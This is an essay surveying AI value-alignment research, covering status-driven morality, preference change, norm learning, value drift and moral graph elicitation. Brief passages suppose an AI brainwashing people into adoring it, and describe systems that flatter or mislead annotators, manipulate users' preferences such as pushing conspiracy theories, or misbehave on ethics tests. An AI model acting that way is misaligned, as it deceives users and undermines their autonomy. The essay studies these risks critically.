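Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, doubts that most people would reflect in the way these proposals require. *Morality is Scary* (2021) draws on *The Status Game* by the journalist Will Storr, who argues that people compete for standing in their group by displaying whatever the group counts as virtue. This competition has led billionaires to fund libraries, but it has also led to witch hunts. Dai worries that alignment researchers picture people as confused about morality and eager to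 correct their mistakes, when only a small minority are like that. An AI that faithfully served everyone else might give them far more power to pursue values that prevailed through competition for status within their group.

Dai later added that the problem is hard even to discuss. People gain status by seeming to hold their values for their own sake, so few will admit that status influences what they value.

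Critics replied that Dai and like-minded writers seldom define status or cite research on it, which lets them use the word to explain almost anything. Groups can also become extreme for reasons other than status. Suppose a group has ten members, one at each point on a scale from 1 (moderate) to 10 (radical). If the three most moderate members lose patience and leave, the average rises from 5.5 to 7, although nobody has changed their mind or competed for status.

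Moral values aren't necessarily mistaken even if Dai is right about where they come from. Scientists compete for status too, and where their colleagues reward accurate results, the competition helps them find the truth. The effect of competing for status depends on whether a group rewards people for being right and for helping others, or just for being loyal.

In a related dispute about evolution, some philosophers argue that natural selection favoured moral beliefs that helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not they were true, and that we therefore have no reason to trust them. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, apply these arguments to AI and recommend a parliamentary approach, in which rival moral views share influence over what the system does. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, by contrast, proposes evolutionary psychology as an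 alternative to coherent extrapolated volition. But a developer who knows why people care about their reputations must still decide which of the things people do for reputation to support.

### An innate drive for approval

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that status matters but thinks it explains less than Dai supposes. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he traces much of social life to two innate sources of reward in the brain. "Sympathy reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy. "Approval reward" makes it pleasant when someone we like or admire thinks well of us, and unpleasant when they think badly of us.

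Imagined approval also motivates people, though more weakly. Byrnes uses this to explain pride, and why people keep to a principle when nobody is watching. Someone may even care how a cartoon hero would judge her. Her motive is hard to describe as a bid for status, since the hero doesn't exist.

If this account is correct, it weakens the first of the three standards. Suppose a man likes both reading in bed and walking alone. Among friends who admire the outdoors, he takes pride in his walks and thinks of reading as a bad habit. Among bookish friends, he approves of his reading and blames his walks on restlessness. His considered view of who he wants to be depends on the company he is in, so asking him to reflect will not free him from its influence.

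Some readers doubted that the desire for approval could explain so much. One pointed out that people who want approval would punish those who break norms only if punishing already won approval, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes suggested that people first get angry with those who actually thwart them, and that others then learn to read anger as a sign of what a person values and can display it to impress their friends. Another thought that people learn much of morality from their culture, with innate instincts playing a smaller part. Dai asked how someone who cares only about truth decides which truths to pursue, and suspected that they unconsciously consider status.

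The theory remains a hypothesis, since nobody has yet identified the groups of neurons it proposes. It is also so broad that critics have asked what behaviour would count against it. Still, Byrnes and Dai disagree more about the psychology of moral values than about their authority. Both hold that people learn what to be proud of from those around them.

Byrnes also suggests that if an extremely capable AI wanted human admiration as people do, the easiest way for it to get more might be to brainwash everyone into adoring it.

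### When the AI system changes the preference

Existing systems can change what people want without a wish for admiration. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which people gave up Facebook before the 2018 US elections. They followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. Facebook as a whole clearly affected its users, but because it combines a ranking algorithm with posts from friends, the experiment can't show how much the algorithm contributed.

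Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what a system should do when its own actions change the preferences it serves. In their model, a person is always in some cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods. Each state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person between states. The developer has to choose which of the person's reward functions to use when evaluating each action.

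Their main example is Bob, whom a system can expose to conspiracy theories. As he is now, Bob rates a day of this at −100. But one day is enough to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further day at +100. If a day without conspiracy theories is worth 0 to him in either state, the totals are:

| Who judges | Exposure for one day | Exposure for three days |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −300 |
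| Bob as he is each day | −100 | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 | +300 |

A system that serves Bob's initial preferences never exposes him. One that serves his later preferences exposes him even if it has only one day. One that serves his current preferences does not expose him if it has only one day, but if it has three, it exposes and converts him because the two good days outweigh the bad one.

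Recommendation systems that maximise clicks over a long period resemble the middle row. Carroll and colleagues compare RLHF to the bottom row, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, so they may prefer one that flatters or misleads them. A single answer will rarely change anyone as much as the conspiracy theories change Bob, but a chatbot that talks to the same person every day has more opportunity to do so.

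The top row looks safest, but it also has problems. If the system first encounters Bob after his conversion, it will work to keep him a conspiracy theorist, even if he starts to have doubts. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that optimized for his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he rated every day at −10.

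Developers can't avoid the choice by making systems plan only a short way ahead. Short-term planning would protect Bob from a system that serves his current preferences, but it encourages clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either allows unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious permits an action only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

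If the example involved violin lessons instead of conspiracy theories, and Bob hated the first lesson but loved the rest, the numbers would be identical, but many people would be glad that somebody made him go. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by retelling their example, and conclude that the mathematics alone may not be enough to identify the right objective. The two stories differ in matters such as whether anyone deceived Bob, which the philosophical standards try to assess.

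### Limits on how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and propose to govern how. They divide preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. A system may then try to improve a person's well-being only within five constraints:

- Inner coherence: it should not set her layers of preference against one another, for instance by feeding a craving that undermines her plans.
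- Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, she should not regret how things went.
- Bounded influence: it may move her preferences only so far from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as no intervention.
- Epistemic integrity: it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- Empowerment: the less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

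Reflective endorsement alone would not protect Bob, because he ends up a contented conspiracy theorist, but epistemic integrity would if the theories are false and the system can detect that. Each constraint can therefore catch cases that another misses, much as the three philosophical standards do, and the proposal is more useful than a search for a single correct set of preferences.

Its mathematics is still preliminary. The formula for bounded influence compares a person's *expected* preferences with and without the system. Suppose a voter would rate a policy at 50 out of 100 if left alone, and the system is equally likely to move her to 20 or to 80. Her expected rating is still 50, so the formula gives an influence of zero, although the system is certain to move her by 30 points. Comparing the full range of possible ratings would fix this.

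Limits on influence over each person can also miss effects on a group. In Kuran's model, a slight change in one teacher's private preference was enough to reverse the staff's vote on the school uniform. A system that caused that change would have stayed within almost any limit on its influence over each teacher. Kanwal and Tran recognise that the problem gets harder when people's preferences develop together, but leave that case to future work.

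The hardest problem is choosing the baseline. Compared with no intervention, the programme in Andhra Pradesh had a large influence, since it led women who had not complained to petition the local government. A strict limit on influence would have forbidden an AI system to do the same. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences already reflect discrimination or addiction. They suggest comparing a tutoring system, for example, with a human tutor instead. For the villagers, the comparison might be with a good health worker, who would tell them what was in the water and then ask what they wanted to do about it.

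## Aligning AI with norms and roles instead of individual preferences

A good health worker meets the standards of the role. Two people may disagree about what the villagers ought to want and still agree that a health worker should tell the villagers what is in their water. Several groups of researchers therefore propose aligning AI systems with norms and role standards, and treating people's preferences as evidence about these standards or as information the system needs to do its job.

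### Preferences as evidence of a standard

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues start from what annotators already do. An InstructGPT contractor who followed her instructions to look for helpful, truthful and harmless answers was judging which answer was better for an assistant to give, not which one she would most like to receive.

If so, a machine can learn a standard from the comparisons, and it is misleading to describe RLHF as alignment with anyone's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the standard is also the better target. One person's preferences change over time, conflict across their roles and may be cruel, so they don't settle how a system should help that person over many years. Adding up everyone's preferences requires a common scale for comparing one person's gains with another's losses, and people don't agree on one. But people with very different aims can often agree on how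 a tutor or a self-driving car should behave. An assistant still has to learn what its user wants, but the standard determines what it should do with that knowledge.

The view that annotators apply a shared standard is only partly right, because those who read "helpful" differently are applying different standards. Even if they all applied the same one, it would not follow that developers should adopt it. The case for aligning AI with norms and roles therefore rests on the claim that people can agree on standards more easily than on how to weigh their preferences.

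The choice between aligning AI with preferences and aligning it with norms matters when what people enjoy differs from what they think is right. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories. A developer who adds up people's preferences will build it, but one who asks what a good writing assistant should do might give copyright holders a veto, even though users far outnumber them.

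### One angry message

Suppose Leila's brother hasn't paid his share of their mother's care. At midnight she asks a chatbot to write him the cruellest message it can and to bring up his divorce. What the chatbot should do depends on its target:

| Target | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| What Leila wants now | Writes the cruellest message it can |
| What Leila will want once she is calm | Guesses that she will regret cruelty and writes something milder |
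| What annotators preferred on average | Uses whatever tone they liked best for such requests |
| The standard of a good assistant | Writes a firm message about the money, explains why it left out the divorce, and lets her decide what to send |

The last row is based on several features that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest for a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it already knows what someone wants, or pretend that a hard choice has an obvious answer. It respects the values behind a request without manipulating them, and it respects other people. The researchers say it might dissuade someone who wishes harm out of anger, and might refuse a direct request to harm others.

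If Leila asks for a sharper version, the chatbot can write one, since she knows her brother better than it does. But it should refuse to write a threat of violence, even if she would still want to send it in the morning. The role standard also protects her brother, so it can conflict with her calm preferences as well as her angry ones.

The right standard also depends on the product. Leibo and colleagues contrast a comedy-writing assistant with a customer-service representative. In a tool for novelists, even a very cruel message may be appropriate, because one character is sending it to another.

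People can still disagree about what makes a good assistant. Some think she writes what she is told and keeps her opinions to herself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to have a definitive standard, and think that the people a standard affects should negotiate it.

### Agreeing on a standard

Negotiation seems to bring preferences back in. Suppose 100 people have to choose a rule for angry messages. The chatbot could write them as asked, give advice before helping, or refuse:

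| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Write | Advise | Refuse |
| 35 | Refuse | Advise | Write |
| 20 | Advise | Refuse | Write |

With the same preferences, the group can end up with a different rule depending on the voting procedure. If the rule with the most first choices wins, the chatbot writes the messages as asked. If the two leading rules go to a run-off, refusing wins by 55 to 45. If the group compares every pair of rules, advising wins by 55 to 45 against writing and 65 to 35 against refusing.

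Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a contractualist approach, in which developers should be able to justify a rule to each person on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. Advising is a strong candidate under this test because nobody ranks it last. But a ranking doesn't show whether an objection is reasonable, and somebody has to choose this test over a majority vote.

A better reply is that adding up individual preferences is worse. A developer who does so has to weigh all the gains and losses to everyone, and people disagree about that even more than about rules for each kind of system, which are all they need to agree on under the norms approach. If negotiations fail, designers can estimate what people would agree to if they bargained. Groups can also run separate systems, provided that these have little effect on anyone else.

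Neither option helps Leila's brother much. The message affects him, but he isn't in the conversation, and any estimate of what he would accept comes from the developer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that technical advances are not enough, and that fair agreement also depends on political and economic institutions that represent people's interests.

### Norms that depend on the relationship

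In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025), Brian Earp and colleagues argue that the right standard for an AI system depends on the relationship it is meant to have. Human relationships involve care, hierarchy, transaction and mating, and norms determine which of these belong in each relationship. For example, a boss may give an employee orders, but not the other way around. AI systems now act as tutors, mental health advisers and romantic partners, so designers have to decide which norms from the human versions of these roles should carry over.

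Some norms of human relationships may not carry over to chatbots, which don't get tired and may not feel anything. A friend who answers Leila's call at three in the morning shows that he cares by losing sleep, but a chatbot gives up nothing by answering. The friend's need for sleep also discourages her from calling every night. Earp and colleagues warn that AI companions may encourage unhealthy dependence and unrealistic expectations of other people.

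A secretary shown Leila's angry message might correct the spelling, a friend might tell her to go to bed, and a therapist might ask what she hopes her brother will feel. Leibo and colleagues add that what is appropriate between friends depends on their history, as when they take turns paying for dinner, while norms among strangers apply more generally. A chatbot that remembers its users shares some history with them, so it falls somewhere between a friend and a stranger.

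Leila may also treat the same chatbot as a secretary, a friend and a therapist within an hour. Courts have rules for judges whose roles conflict, as Ruth's did. There are few comparable rules for chatbots, so the developer will often end up choosing the chatbot's role.

### Finding out a community's norms

No developer could write down the norms of every workplace, family and online forum in advance. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes AI systems that can discover them. In the ICML talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) argued that static documents such as constitutions are not enough, because a society's shared judgements keep changing. According to the talk's abstract, societies get self-interested people to treat others well by classifying behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable and bringing people's conduct into line with that classification, rather than by giving everyone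 the same preferences.

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell define normative competence as the ability to detect social sanctions (such as mockery, criticism and exclusion), work out which behaviour provoked them, and adjust. In their theory, a group has a stable order when its members punish the same things, and members coordinate on what to punish by following a shared source of rulings, such as a court, a council or unwritten custom.

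Sanctions are important evidence because popularity doesn't make something a norm. In Easton, 92% of people choose option A, but if nobody minds when a visitor picks B, choosing A is only a habit. A preference learner would give A a high score, while a normatively competent system would notice that the visitor is free to choose either.

*Normative Modules* (2024) describes an early test with language-model agents in a simulated world, where an institution issued rulings that the community did not follow. As more agents disobeyed the institution, an agent designed to learn norms also learned to disobey it.

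In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) set a harder test. Three language-model agents answered difficult exam questions. Two followed a hidden norm, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because", and shared their reasoning only with agents who did the same. The third, a newcomer, got the reply "No response." until it followed the norm too. The researchers used 48 arbitrary norms so that the newcomer could not have learned them in training.

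Newcomers given only a record of the last ten debates mostly failed to learn the norm, even when they ran on a leading model, and their accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. They did much better when a separate component inferred how the group wrote and then edited the newcomers' messages to match, though results varied widely by norm and model.

The researchers then gave the established agents personal habits that nobody enforced. The newcomers who followed the norm best also copied the most habits. They kept copying when the researchers limited them to 200 words and introduced habits that used up many of those words, such as opening with a sonnet. With the strongest model, Gemma 4 31B, accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half. Children copy pointless actions too, but Stefanie Keupp and colleagues found that they copy fewer when copying has a downside.

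Real communities may be easier to learn from than a group with only two established agents, where one agent's habit can appear in half the messages the newcomer sees. Human colleagues will also often explain a rule to someone who asks. But the newcomers, like a preference learner in Easton, confused what people do with what they require of others.

### Unjust norms and overlapping communities

Even a system that identified norms perfectly could do harm. Leibo and colleagues accept that a shared sense of what is appropriate can stabilise bad behaviour as well as good. In Riyadh, a system that relied on what husbands said about one another's views might have predicted disapproval and advised women against taking jobs, although most of the husbands supported women working. The essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute also calls for AI agents to help enforce norms, which could entrench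 such mistakes.

The forum post *Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback* raises a similar worry that if user feedback continually adjusts a separate AI model for each community, these models might punish dissent and treat majority beliefs as true. The post suggests rewarding the models for pointing out that a view is contested, whatever the view is. A vegetarian in a society where 90% of people eat meat could then reason from her own premise without defending it each time. This works better for opinions than for conduct, because a chatbot that has to act can't just note that people disagree.

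Hadfield and her co-authors point out that institutions can change a group's norms without destroying its order. Businesses in the United States could once turn away customers because of their race, and the law now requires them to serve customers regardless of race. A normatively competent system would have learned the new rule quickly, but it would also have followed the old one before the change. A system that asked what people could reasonably reject would have done better, because the customers who were turned away had good reason to object.

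People also belong to several communities with different norms. Within one country, courts can often decide which norms apply. Under the US Constitution, for example, a religious group may shun members who dress immodestly, but it may not physically abuse children. But when a chatbot has users in a hundred countries, no court has authority over all of them.

### Norms that change

A system that learned its norms several years ago may be out of date, and may also slow changes in its users' values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. People adapt their values to their circumstances and their neighbours, but their assistants pull them towards an outdated picture of their values.

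The effect is easiest to see if everyone is alike and circumstances change at a steady rate. Suppose that in each period:

- circumstances shift by d
- a person closes a share w of the gap between her values and the ones that suit her circumstances
- the assistant's influence closes a share a of the gap between her values and its picture of them
- the assistant closes a share l of the same gap by updating its picture

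Her values then settle at a fixed distance behind her circumstances:

gap = (d / w) × (1 + a / l)

With d = 1 and w = 0.1, someone without an assistant trails by 10. An assistant with a = 0.2 that updates slowly (l = 0.05) widens the gap to 50, while one that updates faster (l = 0.5) widens it to 14. If the assistant never updates, the gap keeps growing.

Tomašev and colleagues also describe "trust traps", in which someone keeps relying on an assistant because it agrees with her, although both are out of date. They conclude that AI systems should adapt as values change.

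The model shows what could happen under its assumptions, but it doesn't measure how strongly real assistants influence people. In the model, values are better the more they suit current conditions, yet Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can be a moral necessity. Faster updating remedies outdated norms, but it also makes an assistant less resistant to an unjust norm when conditions begin to favour it.

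### Values with a structure

Written principles are easier to inspect and revise than a reward model, but Edelman and colleagues argue that plain text leaves too much open to interpretation. Suppose a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. A system told to "be helpful" might supply them because that helps her pass, refuse because she will learn more without them, or explain the concepts without giving the answers. The instruction doesn't rank these options, so the system may treat the next student differently. Laws also need interpretation, but Edelman and colleagues note that a legal system has precedents and procedures for interpreting them.

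They propose "thick models of value", which represent how values and norms are structured and justified while leaving open which ones people should hold. They compare this to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences but not what they can talk about. Such a model can:

- restrict what counts as a value, for example by excluding wealth that someone wants only as a means to something else
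- tie norms to real practices, so that a passing trend does not count as one
- check whether a norm does its job, such as helping people with different interests to live together
- ask whether a new value improves on an old one, for example by correcting an oversight

A thick model could also record that bowing counts as a show of respect, which a bare ranking of actions leaves out. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical. The method they describe in most detail is moral graph elicitation.

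### Moral graph elicitation

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) follows Charles Taylor in defining a value as a criterion that people use in making choices and that is not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want it to be open and to suit an intimate conversation, but only the wish for intimacy expresses a value.

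The researchers recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and one from someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.

A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed participants about what ChatGPT should consider in its response. If someone answered with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot could ask what good the rule protected, or ask about a choice that the participant or someone they admired had made. The aim was to learn what the person had paid attention to when choosing. The chatbot used the answers to write a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The process produced a card for 97% of participants, and the system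 merged cards that expressed the same value.

To connect the cards, GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one and labelled it with the context, such as advising someone in distress. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

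They ranked the values with PageRank, a method designed for web pages, which gives an arrow more weight if it comes from a highly ranked value. Suppose three values each have an arrow to A, and A has an arrow to B. Counting arrows puts A ahead three to one, but PageRank, with its usual settings, scores B at 0.60 and A at 0.53, because B improves on the value that improved on the other three.

Klingefjord and colleagues hoped that this would bring out the views of people with relevant experience. Among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". It rose in the PageRank ranking as the researchers included more people's judgements, but slipped slightly when they counted direct votes. The evidence is encouraging but thin, since the value came up in only about 13 of the 60 relevant conversations.

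Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. People who began with ideological statements felt as well represented as everyone else. The method also did better on questions about legitimacy than two comparison studies, in which 300 people voted on short written statements. These results concern only the interviews and the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on the graph, so they could not say whether people would like how the model behaved.

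### What the interview filters out

The method is designed to leave out slogans, party loyalties and merely instrumental aims. It also makes no recommendation in the roughly 4% of cases where participants' values conflict and no third value reconciles them. The researchers made these decisions when they chose Taylor's definition and wrote the prompts, and GPT-4 applied them in each conversation.

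In one published interview, a participant began by saying that an abortion would be murder. After several questions, the chatbot wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT would help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that it should do this only for Christians, because she thought other religions were false. The chatbot assured her that the card would not guide its interactions with all users, although the graph is meant to guide a model that serves everyone. She accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", but the card she had seen contained no such limit. Other participants judged a different value, "Faith-anchored personal growth", to be wiser than hers.

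A public chatbot probably shouldn't refuse to help Muslims follow their faith. But the participant cared about her condition, repeated it, and didn't drop it when the chatbot asked about her life. The format changed the content of her value here, which a grammar would not do.

Klingefjord and colleagues can reply that participants approve their own cards, and that anyone can trace a winning value back to the people who expressed it. They can also point out that every other method filters people's views too. A vote on slogans, for example, favours whoever writes the best ones. These replies show that the method is unusually open to inspection, but not that its definition of a value is neutral.

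GPT-4 also wrote the stories to make each change of values look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have agreed because the stories were persuasive. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Researchers could test for it by writing an equally persuasive story in which the same person's values change in the opposite direction.

Because the interviews question people one at a time, they can also miss preferences that people hold as a group.

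### Training a model to meet a standard

Even if everyone agreed on a standard, developers would still have to train a model to meet it in situations the training didn't cover. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic report some success with older versions of the company's model Claude. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

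These findings suggest that models can learn more from reasons and advice than from examples of approved behaviour alone, but they don't show how far the improvement extends. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, writing for another Anthropic team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

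Both reports can be right, because training may carry over to one kind of new situation and not to another. A chatbot might learn to advise Leila before it drafts an angry message, but still send the same message without comment once it has access to her email account. Under an agreed standard, this would clearly be a failure, but developers would have to test the chatbot in both settings to discover it.
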